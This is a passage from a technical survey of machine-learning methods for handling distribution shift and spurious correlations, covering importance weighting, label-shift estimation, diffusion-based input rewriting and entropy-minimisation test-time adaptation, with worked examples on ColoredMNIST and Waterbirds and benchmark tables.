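In one version of ColoredMNIST, the digit always agrees with the label, while the colour agrees with it 90% of the time in the source and 10% in the target. Images whose digit and colour values match get a weight of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9, and the others get 0.9/0.1 = 9. The colour rule misclassifies exactly the mismatched images, which make up 10% of the source, so weighting correctly estimates its target error as 0.1 × 9 = 90% without using any target labels.

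The estimate can be badly wrong if p(y|x) also changes. When the digit agrees with the label only 75% of the time, the same procedure estimates the colour rule's target accuracy at 81%, but its true accuracy is 10%.

Large weights also make the estimate noisy. In the perfect-digit example, 1,000 weighted source images are equivalent to only about 123 equally weighted ones by the usual measure, (Σw)²/Σw². If only one source image in 1,000 had differing values, its weight would be 900 and the result would depend on a handful of images. If no source images had differing values, the weight would be undefined and the source data would contain nothing about the kind of image that makes up 90% of the target. Redko and colleagues describe a related measure of overlap, the smallest ratio of source to target probability over a chosen collection of regions, which is 1/9 in this example.

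Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* that even under covariate shift, with overlap and other strong assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

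Redko and colleagues give a small example where unlabelled inputs are essential. The source has three equally common inputs on a line, with label 1 at both ends and label 0 in the middle, so no linear rule classifies all three correctly. The target contains only the middle input and one of the ends. A linear rule can classify both correctly, and the unlabelled target inputs show which end is present.

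Ben-David and colleagues show how much the benefit of weighting depends on the assumption. In their example, with one choice of numbers, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and all target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. The label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The classifier must predict 1 below some cutoff and 0 above it.

- Without weighting, the best cutoff is 0.7, which gives a source error of 10% and predicts 0 for every target input.
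- With weighting, only inputs above 0.9 count, so the best cutoff is 1 and the classifier predicts 1 for every target input.

Weighting reduces the error from 100% to 0% if the target labels follow the source rule, but raises it from 0% to 100% if they are reversed. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases.

Weighting matters in this example because no single cutoff fits the source. When a model can fit every training example, weighting may change little, because the maximum-margin solution depends on which examples occur, not how often, and positive weights leave it unchanged. In the linear model of Puli and colleagues, weights would correct the estimate of target accuracy, but training for long enough would still lead to the solution that uses the shortcut.

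Some methods avoid weights by learning features that have the same distribution in both domains and still predict the source labels well. Meeting these two conditions does not guarantee low error in the target. Suppose the colour always agrees with the label in the source and never does in the target. If a network keeps only the colour, half its feature values are 1 in both domains, so the feature distributions match perfectly, but its error is zero in the source and 100% in the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) construct similar counterexamples, and the second paper emphasises that the theory used to justify such methods does not require the domains to overlap.

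### Estimating the new correlation

Test-time label-shift adaptation, the method of Sun and colleagues, assumes label shift over pairs instead of covariate shift. For label y and cue z, p(x|y, z) stays the same while the shares of the combinations change. Correcting the predictions requires the new shares, which the method estimates from unlabelled inputs:

1. Train a classifier on the source to predict both y and z, then calibrate it so that its probabilities match observed frequencies.
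2. Start with the source shares of the combinations.
3. For each target input, multiply the source probability of each combination by the ratio of its estimated target share to its source share, then rescale.
4. Average these probabilities over the target inputs. The averages are the new estimates of the shares.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle. Then add up the probabilities over z to get a prediction for y.

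Steps 3 and 4 form an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. It has a single best solution if the inputs contain enough information to distinguish the combinations.

In the original ColoredMNIST, the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in both domains, while the colour's agreement falls from 90% to 10%. Among target images with colour value 1, 30% have digit value 1. If q is the share of these images with label 1, then 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q) = 0.30, so q = 0.10, and the reversed correlation can be detected from unlabelled images. With exact probabilities, EM reaches the same answer gradually. Its estimate of the colour's agreement falls from 90% to 81%, 69% and 56% in the first three rounds, is about 18% after ten, and approaches 10%. The first update equals the importance-weighting estimate because both use the source p(y|x).

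The calculation works because the assumption fixes the digit's reliability at 75%. That assumption rules out the second target at the start of this section, where the digit is 90% reliable. If that target occurs anyway, its inputs look exactly like the source inputs, so EM leaves the shares unchanged. The classifier keeps following the colour and scores 75%, although following the digit would score 90%.

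Sun and colleagues tested the method on a version of ColoredMNIST in which the digit determines the label. They trained a small network on a source where 95% of images had the usual pairing of label and colour, then varied the pairing across 21 targets, from always usual to always reversed. They measured how often a random image with label 1 scored higher than a random image with label 0. Adapted classifiers lost their advantage over classifiers that ignore colour when colour and label were unrelated. EM used batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images, and the larger batches gave results closer to those of a classifier given the true shares.

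The pattern was much the same on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the cue was the patient's sex. In both experiments the researchers created the targets by changing only the shares, so the method's central assumption held by design.

Results on standard benchmarks were mixed. The table gives average accuracy. The MultiNLI task is to decide how one sentence relates logically to another, and the cue is the presence of negation words.

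| Dataset | Share of largest group, source → target | Ordinary training | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 73% → 39% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| CelebA | 44% → 49% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| MultiNLI | 49% → 49% | 82.7% | 82.6% |
| CivilComments | 55% → 65% | 88.0% | 85.0% |

Adaptation helped only on Waterbirds, which has the largest change in group shares. On CivilComments the largest group became even more common, which favours ordinary training. Sun and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for a version without the EM step, so these results do not show how adaptation affects the worst group.

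The method also needs cue labels in the source data, though it gave good results in a preliminary experiment with up to 90% of those labels missing. Including more cues in z makes it more plausible that p(x|y, z) stays fixed, but it also means estimating more shares.

### When test-time adaptation can recover

Most test-time adaptation methods do not estimate shares. They update the model to reduce a proxy loss, a quantity computed from inputs alone. Entropy minimisation, for example, relies on the classes being separated by regions with few inputs. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, give a general condition for such updates to work. If ψ is the proxy loss and ℓ the true loss, their gradients must satisfy

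⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ

with α > 0 and ζ ≥ 0. When ζ is small, a step that lowers the proxy loss usually lowers the true loss too, and a larger α means a stronger signal.

They assume that this holds near the original model and that updates stay in that neighbourhood. They also assume that both losses are smooth and well-behaved there, that the target distribution changes by a limited amount at each step, and that the dependence between inputs fades quickly with time. Recovery time is the number of batches after a shift until the model's loss stays close to that of the model with the lowest proxy loss nearby. When ζ is small enough, it is roughly proportional to

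C / (B · α² · ε)

where B is the batch size, ε is the permitted excess loss, and C is 1 for independent inputs and larger when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. Halving α makes recovery take four times as long. In a simulation with a single parameter, recovery took 19 batches at α = 0.2 and 77 at α = 0.1.

Zhou and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form for a simple gradient method, with an extra logarithmic factor. For ζ = 0, they prove a matching lower bound for all methods that receive only noisy gradients of the proxy loss. The analysis of the simple method limits how large ζ can be. They also state that no algorithm can guarantee recovery if ζ is too large, but their lower bound does not establish this, because it gets smaller as ζ grows.

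The condition on the gradients takes the place of the missing labels. Where the proxy loss is lowest, its gradient is zero, so the inequality requires ‖∇ℓ‖² ≤ ζ/α, which means the true loss must be almost flat there too. Two targets with identical inputs have the same proxy loss, and so the same lowest point, but their true losses are lowest at different models. If ζ is small, the condition can hold for at most one of them, and checking which one requires labels.

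Zhou and colleagues used labels to measure the alignment of the two gradients for Tent, a method based on entropy minimisation. The alignment was positive on ImageNet-C and two similar benchmarks of corrupted images, and Tent improved accuracy on all 15 corruptions in each, by 14 to 23 points on average. The size of the alignment did not predict the size of the gain across benchmarks, since the benchmark with the smallest alignment (0.07) had the largest gain. The sign was more informative, because when the researchers made neighbouring ImageNet-C inputs strongly dependent, the alignment fell to −0.03 and accuracy dropped by 12.7 points. The corruption was unrelated to the label in all these tests, so they do not show whether the alignment stays positive when a spurious correlation reverses.

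## Rewriting test inputs to resemble the training data

Input adaptation can work on a single test image, without a batch of target data. Stain normalisation, which recolours tissue slides, is a simple form. For photographs, the best-studied methods use diffusion models, which can turn a noisy image into one that resembles their training data.

### How diffusion-driven adaptation works

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, introduced diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA). They train a classifier on labelled source images and a diffusion model on source images without labels, then leave both unchanged. Each test image x₀ goes through four steps:

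1. Add random noise. The noisy image is √ᾱ·x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ)·ε, where ε is Gaussian noise and ᾱ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps grows.
2. Remove the noise in the same number of small steps with the diffusion model. Because this model has learned only from source images, the result should look like one.
3. During each of these steps, compare the current estimate of the finished image with the original. Both first pass through a low-pass filter, which shrinks an image and enlarges it again so that only coarse structure remains. Then adjust the image slightly to reduce the difference.
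4. Classify both the original and the rewritten image, average the two sets of class probabilities, and choose the class with the highest average.

The comparison in step 3 keeps the image's layout while the diffusion model redraws the fine detail. The averaging in step 4 limits the damage when the rewritten image is harder to recognise than the original.

### The trade-off in the amount of noise

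Noise can remove a shift because it makes different images look alike. Take two equally likely images, and let ‖Δ‖ be the square root of the sum of their squared pixel differences. After noise has been added to one of them, the best possible test identifies which one it was with probability

Φ(½ · ‖Δ‖ · √(ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ)))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This falls towards 50% as the noise increases. Suppose a corruption changes an image by 10 units, while changing its class would take 40. At a noise level where the square root is 0.1, the test detects the corruption 69% of the time and the class 98% of the time. A diffusion model could then remove much of the corruption and still restore the right object. If the corruption were the larger change, any noise level that hid it would hide the class even better.

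Gao and colleagues describe the same trade-off. Adding enough noise to remove the shift can also erase the class, because the two kinds of information are often entangled. Guidance from the original image helps preserve the class but can also bring back part of the corruption. Using only the rewritten images, a ResNet-50 classifier scored 50.4% on shot noise and 22.2% on elastic distortion when the filter shrank images by a factor of two, which keeps more of the original. With a factor of eight, it scored 40.4% and 41.6%. As a compromise, DDA uses a factor of four for every corruption.

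Rewriting can also lower accuracy when there is no shift to remove. Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Everything to the Synthetic*, applied DDA's rewriting to ordinary ImageNet validation photographs. The accuracy of ConvNeXt-B, a more recent network, fell from 83.9% to 65.1% with 500 noise steps and to 41.5% with 1,000, although the rewritten images looked much the same to people. They attribute the loss to subtle differences between real and synthetic images. Training the classifier further on synthetic images raised accuracy from 65.1% to 70.6%, so these differences explain part of the loss. Some of the remaining 13-point loss may be due to the noise erasing class information.

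An earlier method, DiffPure, uses only steps 1 and 2. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced it as a defence against adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to mislead a classifier. In tests on such attacks, *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise steadily increased robustness but lowered accuracy on unattacked images. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (2024) includes an example in which purification without guidance from the classifier removed a wing from an aeroplane.

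### Results on corrupted photographs

Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. The table gives average accuracy over the 15 corruptions, with accuracy on the uncorrupted photographs for comparison. Swin is another recent network design.

| Classifier | Uncorrupted | Corrupted | DiffPure | DDA, rewritten image only | DDA, both images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 16.8% | 28.4% | 29.7% |
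| Swin-T | 81.2% | 33.1% | 24.8% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 39.3% | 28.8% | 39.3% | 44.2% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 40.5% | 28.9% | 38.6% | 44.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9% | 45.6% | 32.7% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

DDA improved every classifier's accuracy, while DiffPure lowered it. But for the two largest networks, DDA's rewritten images alone gave lower accuracy than the corrupted originals. DDA improved those networks only by averaging their predictions on the original and rewritten images, which helps because the classifier makes different mistakes on the two versions.

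The average also hides large differences between corruptions. In the more detailed results of Guo and colleagues for ConvNeXt-B, DDA raised accuracy on seven corruptions, lowered it on seven and left one unchanged:

| Corruption | No rewriting | DiffPure | DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 48.0% | 42.6% | 59.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 29.5% | 34.3% | 46.9% |
| Fog | 51.5% | 9.1% | 41.9% |
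| Low contrast | 52.0% | 3.0% | 48.1% |

Gaussian noise is the easiest corruption to remove, because diffusion models learn to remove it. Fog and low contrast are harder because they shrink the pixel differences that identify an object, so the same amount of added noise probably erases more information about its class. They are also coarse enough to pass through DDA's filter, so the guidance tends to restore both effects. Gao and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model may treat foggy images as natural because its training data contain similar images.

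In *Turn Down the Noise*, Raman, Kannan and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewritten images are closer to the source. They used a variant of DDA's rewriting procedure on CIFAR-10-C, which contains small photographs with the same types of corruption. For each corruption, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish the images from clean ones and converted its accuracy into a distance closely related to the quantity d in the bound on target error. Rewriting reduced this distance from 1.17 to 0.42 for Gaussian noise, but barely changed it for fog (0.99 to 1.00) and low contrast (1.29 to 1.31).

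DDA handles each image separately, so its predictions do not depend on which other images arrive with it. Methods that learn from batches can perform poorly if a batch is small, contains mostly one class or mixes several corruptions. With ResNet-50 and batches of 64, for example, Tent, one such method, scored 37.8% on shuffled images but 10.4% on images sorted by class, while DDA scored 29.7% on both.

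DDA's disadvantage is that it must repeat its whole computation for every image, which took 13.5 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware. A faster sampling method reduced this to 2.4 seconds, but accuracy fell from 29.7% to 27.0%. Raman and colleagues both rewrote the inputs and updated the model, which lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C to 14.5%, compared with 33.0% for DDA and 16.2% for the best method that only updated the model.

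### GDA, synthetic-domain alignment and newer methods

DDA's filter is a crude way to separate content from corruption. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GDA*, replaced it with three other forms of guidance:

- A content term keeps each patch of the rewritten image similar to the same patch of the original.
- A style term uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to move the image towards a description such as "photo-realistic".
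- An entropy term makes 16 altered copies of the image and favours changes that make the classifier's average prediction over them more confident.

GDA then uses the rewritten image only if the classifier is more confident about it than about the original. With ResNet-50, it scored 31.8% on ImageNet-C at the highest severity, about two points more than DDA, and took 3.5 seconds per image. It also helped with changes of style, raising accuracy from 37.0% to 44.5% on ImageNet-Rendition, which contains paintings, cartoons and similar depictions. DDA reached 42.0%. On sketches, GDA raised accuracy only from 23.0% to 25.5%.

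Tsai and colleagues weighted the three terms differently on different benchmarks. On Rendition, accuracy ranged from 38.6% to 44.5% when only the style term's weight changed. Choosing good weights for a new domain could therefore require labelled target images, which an input-side fix is supposed to make unnecessary.

Guo and colleagues kept DDA's rewriting procedure and adapted the classifier to it. In their method, synthetic-domain alignment (SDA), a second diffusion model generates 50,000 labelled images. These go through the same noising and denoising as the test images will, and the classifier trains on the results before deployment. SDA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from DDA's 29.7% to 32.5% with ResNet-50, and from 49.4% to 51.9% with ConvNeXt-B. ResNet-50 reached 31.9% with only one generated image per class, so the classifier seems mainly to learn what rewritten images look like,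 rather than more about the classes.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) still listed DDA, GDA and SDA among the main methods of input adaptation. Two newer methods, FDD and FOCUS, preserve different spatial frequencies depending on the input. To save computation, TF-Cal uses no generative model and instead adjusts the strength of different frequencies to match a source prototype. Lens changes the sensor settings before the camera takes the picture. Niu and colleagues recommend input adaptation when the model's parameters are inaccessible and the corruption is recoverable. They warn that repeated denoising is slow and may alter content that the task depends on.

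### Removing a watermark

ImageNet-W comes closer than ImageNet-C to testing whether rewriting removes a surface cue, because it adds a watermark to ImageNet photographs and many classifiers use watermarks as a shortcut. Gao and colleagues found that DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy on these images from 47.4% to 58.3%. The classifier scores 76.6% on the original photographs, so DDA recovered a little over a third of the lost accuracy.

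The benefit depended heavily on the classifier. In tests by Guo and colleagues, which had a different baseline, DDA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.8% but lowered Swin-B's from 69.1% to 68.3%. SDA improved all five classifiers they tested and raised Swin-B's accuracy to 70.6%.

A watermark is a favourable case because removing it leaves the object intact. If the diffusion model removes every trace of the watermark, the prediction for the rewritten image no longer depends on it. DDA's final prediction still can, because DDA averages the predictions for the original and rewritten images. With two classes, if the classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.9 on the original, it must give the right class more than 0.9 on the rewritten image to correct the mistake. Even perfect rewriting would therefore only partly repair the system unless DDA dropped the averaging, which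 protects it from bad rewrites.

### A waterbird on land

A changed correlation between bird and background is harder to deal with, because both parts of the image are familiar from the source data. The Waterbirds training set contains many waterbirds, many land backgrounds and 56 images that combine the two. There may be no corruption to remove, so a rewriting method that works as intended could leave the image unchanged and the classifier still wrong. The same is true of the two-bit ColoredMNIST, where all four combinations of digit and colour occur in the source.

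DDA handles each image separately, which protects it from badly composed batches but prevents it from detecting that a correlation has changed. Such a change is a change in how often each combination occurs, which cannot be determined from one image. The method of Sun and colleagues estimates those frequencies from many inputs, so it can detect the change in some cases.

The main experiments on DDA, GDA and SDA do not include Waterbirds, so the effect of these methods on its images must be inferred, starting here from an ideal diffusion model without guidance. For such a model, the chance of drawing image A from the source and rewriting it as B equals the chance of drawing B and rewriting it as A, because both routes pass through the same noisy images. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the source and waterbirds on land 1.2%, so on average a waterbird on land is about 60 times as likely to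 become a landbird on land as the reverse.

How often this happens depends on the noise. Land and water differ in colour over most of the image, while identifying the species may depend on small details of the beak or plumage, so noise may hide the species before it hides the background. If it hid the species completely but left the land visible, the ideal model would draw a landbird about 98% of the time, the share of landbirds among source images with a land background. DDA's filter would help preserve the bird's outline, which may be enough to recognise a duck, but it would also preserve the land.

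The model could also change the background to match the bird, which would help a classifier that relies on the background. But the noise would have to hide the background while leaving the species recognisable, which is less likely for the same reason.

Several results support the assumption that diffusion models learn the common pairing. In *Diffusing DeBias*, Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on Waterbirds to generate images of a requested class. Checks by two annotators and an automatic captioning model showed that the images usually had the expected background, and Ciranni and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the correlation. *Balancing Act* (2024) describes the same tendency in Stable Diffusion, which usually put a crow on land and a duck on water when the prompt did not mention a background.

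Both models generated images from pure noise, whereas DDA starts from a real photograph that constrains the result. Inpainting is closer to rewriting, because the model fills in a missing part of an image from the rest. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) argues that spurious correlations in the training data inevitably bias inpainting as well. Gao and colleagues themselves warn that a diffusion model trained on biased data may push target images towards those biases.

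GDA's entropy term could add to the problem. A classifier that relies on the background tends to be most confident when bird and background match, so guidance towards higher confidence would favour the common pairings. It would also not correct the error when the classifier already labels a waterbird on land "landbird" with high confidence.

Waterbirds on land are so rare in the source data that average accuracy there would barely fall if rewriting caused the classifier to mislabel them. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) similarly reports that purification with diffusion models caused errors on images that differed slightly from the training data and that the classifier had previously labelled correctly. Accuracy on the usual test images did not reveal these errors. On Waterbirds, a direct test would compare accuracy in each of the four groups before and after rewriting,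 and check whether the birds in the rewritten images still belong to the same class.

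## Updating the model on unlabelled test inputs

Unlike input adaptation, test-time adaptation changes the classifier, which could in principle reduce its reliance on a spurious feature. Most methods adjust only the normalisation layers, a small part of the model, and many do so to make its predictions more confident. This works well on corrupted photographs but often lowers worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The methods that do best on Waterbirds rely on an assumption about which features are stable.

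### Recomputing normalisation statistics

Each layer of an image network produces many channels, and each channel records how strongly some pattern appears at every position in the image. A batch normalisation layer puts the channels on a common scale. For each channel value x, it subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

x′ = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

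Ordinary training fixes the normalisation mean μ and standard deviation σ at values estimated from the source data. Normalisation adaptation recomputes them from the current batch of target images.

Recomputing the batch statistics on the test inputs undoes some shifts exactly. Suppose a corruption turns every channel value x into c·x + d, with c positive. The batch mean μ becomes c·μ + d and the standard deviation σ becomes c·σ, so the normalised value is (c·x + d − c·μ − d)/(c·σ) = (x − μ)/σ, the same as without the corruption. Real corruptions are more complicated, but the gains can still be large. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested a network on CIFAR-100-C, a set of small corrupted photographs in 100 classes. At the highest severity, recomputing the statistics lowered the error from 67.2% to 42.6%.

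Recomputing the statistics from test batches requires each batch to have a typical mix of classes. If a channel is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, the mean of a batch of cats is +1, and subtracting it removes the signal that identifies them. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested the method on uncorrupted photographs from ten classes, ordered so that the mix of classes in each batch was very uneven. Recomputing the statistics raised the error from 7.8% to 77.8%.

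A correlation can also change without affecting these statistics. In the two-bit ColoredMNIST, half the images have colour value 1 in both source and target, so a channel that records only colour has the same mean and standard deviation in both. Yet colour agrees with the label in 90% of source images and only 10% of target images. In Waterbirds, the share of water backgrounds does rise, from about a quarter in training to half in the test set. Recomputing the statistics then shifts a background channel by the same amount for every image and slightly reduces its spread, which does little to stop the classifier from using it. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, normalisation adaptation lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 70.9% to 61.9%.

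### Tent

Tent recomputes the statistics and also trains γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. It handles each batch in four steps:

1. Pass the images through the network, computing μ and σ for every normalisation layer from the batch.
2. Output the predictions.
3. Compute the entropy of each prediction, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ.
4. Move every γ and β a small step in the direction that lowers the entropy over the batch.

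The new values of γ and β take effect with the next batch. Wang and colleagues did not update the other parameters because the trained model is the only record of the source data, and larger changes could make it diverge from what it had learned.

On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent reached an error of 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for normalisation alone. This was the best result at the time, but later methods have improved on it. Tent also cut the error of a classifier trained on house numbers from 18.2% to 10.0% on handwritten digits. It failed in the opposite direction, raising the error of a classifier trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% on house numbers.

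With two classes, the loss is easy to analyse. Let t be the logarithm of the odds that the model gives to label 1, and p the corresponding probability. The slope of the entropy with respect to t is

−t · p(1 − p)

so lowering the entropy pushes t away from zero, towards the label that the model already prefers. The push is strongest when the preferred label has a probability of about 82%, and it fades as the prediction approaches either certainty or an even split.

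### Why more confidence helps at first

Wang and colleagues motivated Tent by observing that confident predictions are more often correct, which suggests that Tent works by reinforcing correct predictions. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found that this is only partly true. They adapted a network to ImageNet photographs with moderate noise after removing the 45% of images that it already classified correctly. Accuracy on separate images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points without any removal. When they removed every image whose correct label was among the network's top ten guesses, accuracy rose by 7.9 points.

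Wrong predictions can help because all images share the same γ and β. Lowering the entropy changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. Images with similar embeddings then form tighter clusters. As long as each cluster stays near the average embedding of the right class in the training data, the network labels more of the cluster's images correctly.

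But tighter clusters do not guarantee higher accuracy. Press and colleagues ran Tent for 50,000 updates on three collections of corrupted images. The clusters tightened in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. While accuracy rose, the clusters stayed close to the training classes. Later they drifted away, and larger drifts were associated with larger losses of accuracy (correlation −0.79).

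This account suggests a risk for a classifier that relies on a spurious feature. If the background dominates the embeddings, the update may tighten clusters of land scenes and water scenes instead of clusters of landbirds and waterbirds.

The outcome also depends on how balanced the network's initial predictions are. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trained a network on tissue patches from one hospital and adapted it to others, where about half the patches were normal. At one new hospital, the network initially classified 62.8% of patches as normal, and entropy minimisation reduced this to 52.4%. At another, the share rose from 85.0% to 100%. On foggy ImageNet photographs, a network initially labelled 25.5% of images "geyser", a class that makes up 0.2% of them, and adaptation raised this to 99.3%.

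Nielen and colleagues explain that the shift moves part of one class across the decision boundary before adaptation begins, and entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster on the wrong side. They divide each image's loss by the number of classes times the share of predictions that went to its predicted class. With two classes and predictions split 85% to 15%, images in the common class get a weight of 0.59 and those in the rare class 3.33, so both classes have equal total weight. This prevented collapse in their experiments, but it would not correct every reliance on a cue. For example, a classifier that follows the background in the Waterbirds test set predicts each class half the time, so all the weights would be equal.

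### When self-training removes a spurious feature

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, proved that entropy minimisation can eliminate a model's dependence on a spurious feature. In their setting, entropy minimisation is equivalent to self-training, in which a model trains on its own predictions as if they were labels, if the model updates those labels after every step.

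The model is linear, with score w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The stable features are x₁ and the spurious ones x₂. In the target, x₂ follows a bell curve centred on zero and is independent of both x₁ and the label. The loss is the average of exp(−|score|), which behaves much like entropy, and after each step the algorithm rescales the weights to a total length of 1. The theorem states that w₂ shrinks towards zero, falling below any small length ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). It has two main conditions:

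- The values of x₁ form smooth, single-peaked clusters, and some classifier that uses only x₁ keeps them well away from the decision boundary.
- The starting classifier already has a low loss in the target. Its w₁ has length at least ½, and x₂ contributes only a little variation to the score.

The conditions are needed because the spurious feature x₂ raises the average loss on some examples and lowers it on others. If x₁ alone gives a fairly high score, the noise from x₂ raises the average loss, because moving the score towards the boundary raises the loss more than moving it equally far away lowers it. Training therefore reduces w₂. If x₁ alone gives a score near zero, any noise moves the score away from the boundary, which lowers the loss, so training increases w₂.

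Chen and colleagues describe a case where the second effect outweighs the first. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ are both single numbers. For 95% of target examples, x₁ equals +M or −M, according to the label, and for the other 5% it equals 0. The variance of x₂ is 1. The table gives the loss for three values of w₂.

| Spurious weight w₂ | Loss, M = 20 | Loss, M = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.177 |
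| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.225 |
| 0.9 | 0.028 | 0.447 |

With M = 20, minimising the loss raises the spurious weight from 0.1 to about 0.9. The model is so confident on the majority examples that their loss is almost zero and does little to limit the increase. Accuracy is 97.5% at all three weights, because the model classifies every majority example correctly and guesses on the rest. Measuring only target accuracy would therefore not reveal that the model had become more dependent on the spurious feature.

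With M = 2, the majority still have a non-negligible loss, so minimisation lowers the spurious weight instead. The weight stops near 0.1 rather than reaching zero because the example still consists of isolated clusters, which the theorem's assumptions exclude.

In simulations on coloured digits and CelebA photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the result also holds for neural networks, and that they too need a reasonably accurate starting classifier. The theorem also requires the spurious feature to be unrelated to the label in the target data. ColoredMNIST violates this condition because the relationship between colour and label is reversed in the test set. Waterbirds satisfies it because each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water in the test set, so any failure there must come from another condition not being met.

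### Confident errors on Waterbirds

*Entropy Is Not Enough* identifies a likely cause. In the worst group, the quarter of test images with the most confident predictions had the lowest accuracy. Several methods developed after Tent, including EATA and SAR, adapt only on confident predictions, on the assumption that these are reliable, but in this group that rule favours the images the model is most likely to misclassify.

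A two-feature linear classifier shows why such errors do damage. Its bird feature is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and its background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land. A positive score means "waterbird". One step of entropy minimisation adds a positive multiple of the features to the classifier's weights when it predicts "waterbird" and subtracts one when it predicts "landbird".

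| Image | Prediction | Weight on bird | Weight on background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Right | Rises | Rises |
| Waterbird on land | Right | Rises | Falls |
| Waterbird on land | Wrong | Falls | Rises |

Landbirds change the weights in the same way, with land and water swapped. Images with the usual background raise the bird and background weights equally, so the balance between the two depends on images with the unusual background. If the method selects mainly the misclassified images from that second group, adaptation makes the model depend more on the background.

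*Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* therefore adds a second test, in a method called DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"). It cuts each image into patches, shuffles them and classifies the result. Shuffling destroys the bird's shape but preserves local colour and texture, including most of what distinguishes water from forest. The score is

(probability of the predicted class on the original) − (probability of that class on the shuffled image)

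Suppose a model gives "landbird" a probability of 0.95. If the probability is still 0.93 after shuffling, the prediction probably came from the background, so DeYO does not adapt on that image. If it drops to 0.50, the prediction depended on shape. DeYO minimises entropy only on images with low entropy and a large drop, and gives more weight to those that do best on both measures.

The test assumes that shape is stable and that the cue survives shuffling, but either assumption can be false. The metal token that identified a hospital in the X-rays described by Geirhos and colleagues has its own shape, so a prediction based on it could pass. The test could also reject a correct prediction based on fine texture.

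### The 2026 comparison

In April 2026, Nguyen Phuong, Nguyen The Minh and colleagues, in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*, extended this idea with a method called DualTTA. It adds a transformation meant to leave the content intact, which randomly changes the mean and spread of the channels in an early layer. This imitates a change in colour, contrast or texture. DualTTA then uses two groups of images:

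- A prediction is likely correct if shuffling lowers its probability by more than 0.4 and the change of style lowers it by less than 0.7. DualTTA minimises entropy on these images.
- A prediction is likely incorrect if shuffling lowers its probability by less than 0.4 and the change of style lowers it by more than 0.7. DualTTA maximises entropy on these images, with half the weight, to make the model less confident about them.

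On 50,000 images with one type of ImageNet-C noise, 71% of the predictions in the likely-correct group were right and 82% of those in the likely-incorrect group were wrong, so the selection is informative but makes many errors.

The table gives average and worst-group accuracy for DualTTA and earlier methods.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
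|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.8% | 62.9% | 63.5% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.6% | 55.0% | 56.5% | 9.0% |
| SAR | 82.9% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| EATA | 80.7% | 52.2% | 60.7% | 17.6% |
| DeYO | 87.2% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 65.6% |
| DualTTA | 88.4% | 72.5% | 82.1% | 68.8% |

On Waterbirds, Tent raised average accuracy by 1.8 points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 7.9 points, so the average alone is misleading. The worst-group loss is the more reliable effect. In the original DeYO experiments, Tent lowered worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 54.1% and barely changed the average. SAR and EATA, which select confident predictions, did slightly worse than Tent on the worst group, as would be expected from the two-feature example.

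DeYO and DualTTA raised both measures, which is good evidence that the adapted models depended less on the background. The repair is partial, since their worst-group accuracy was still about 15 points below the average. DualTTA beat DeYO by only half a point on the worst Waterbirds group, which is too little to rank them.

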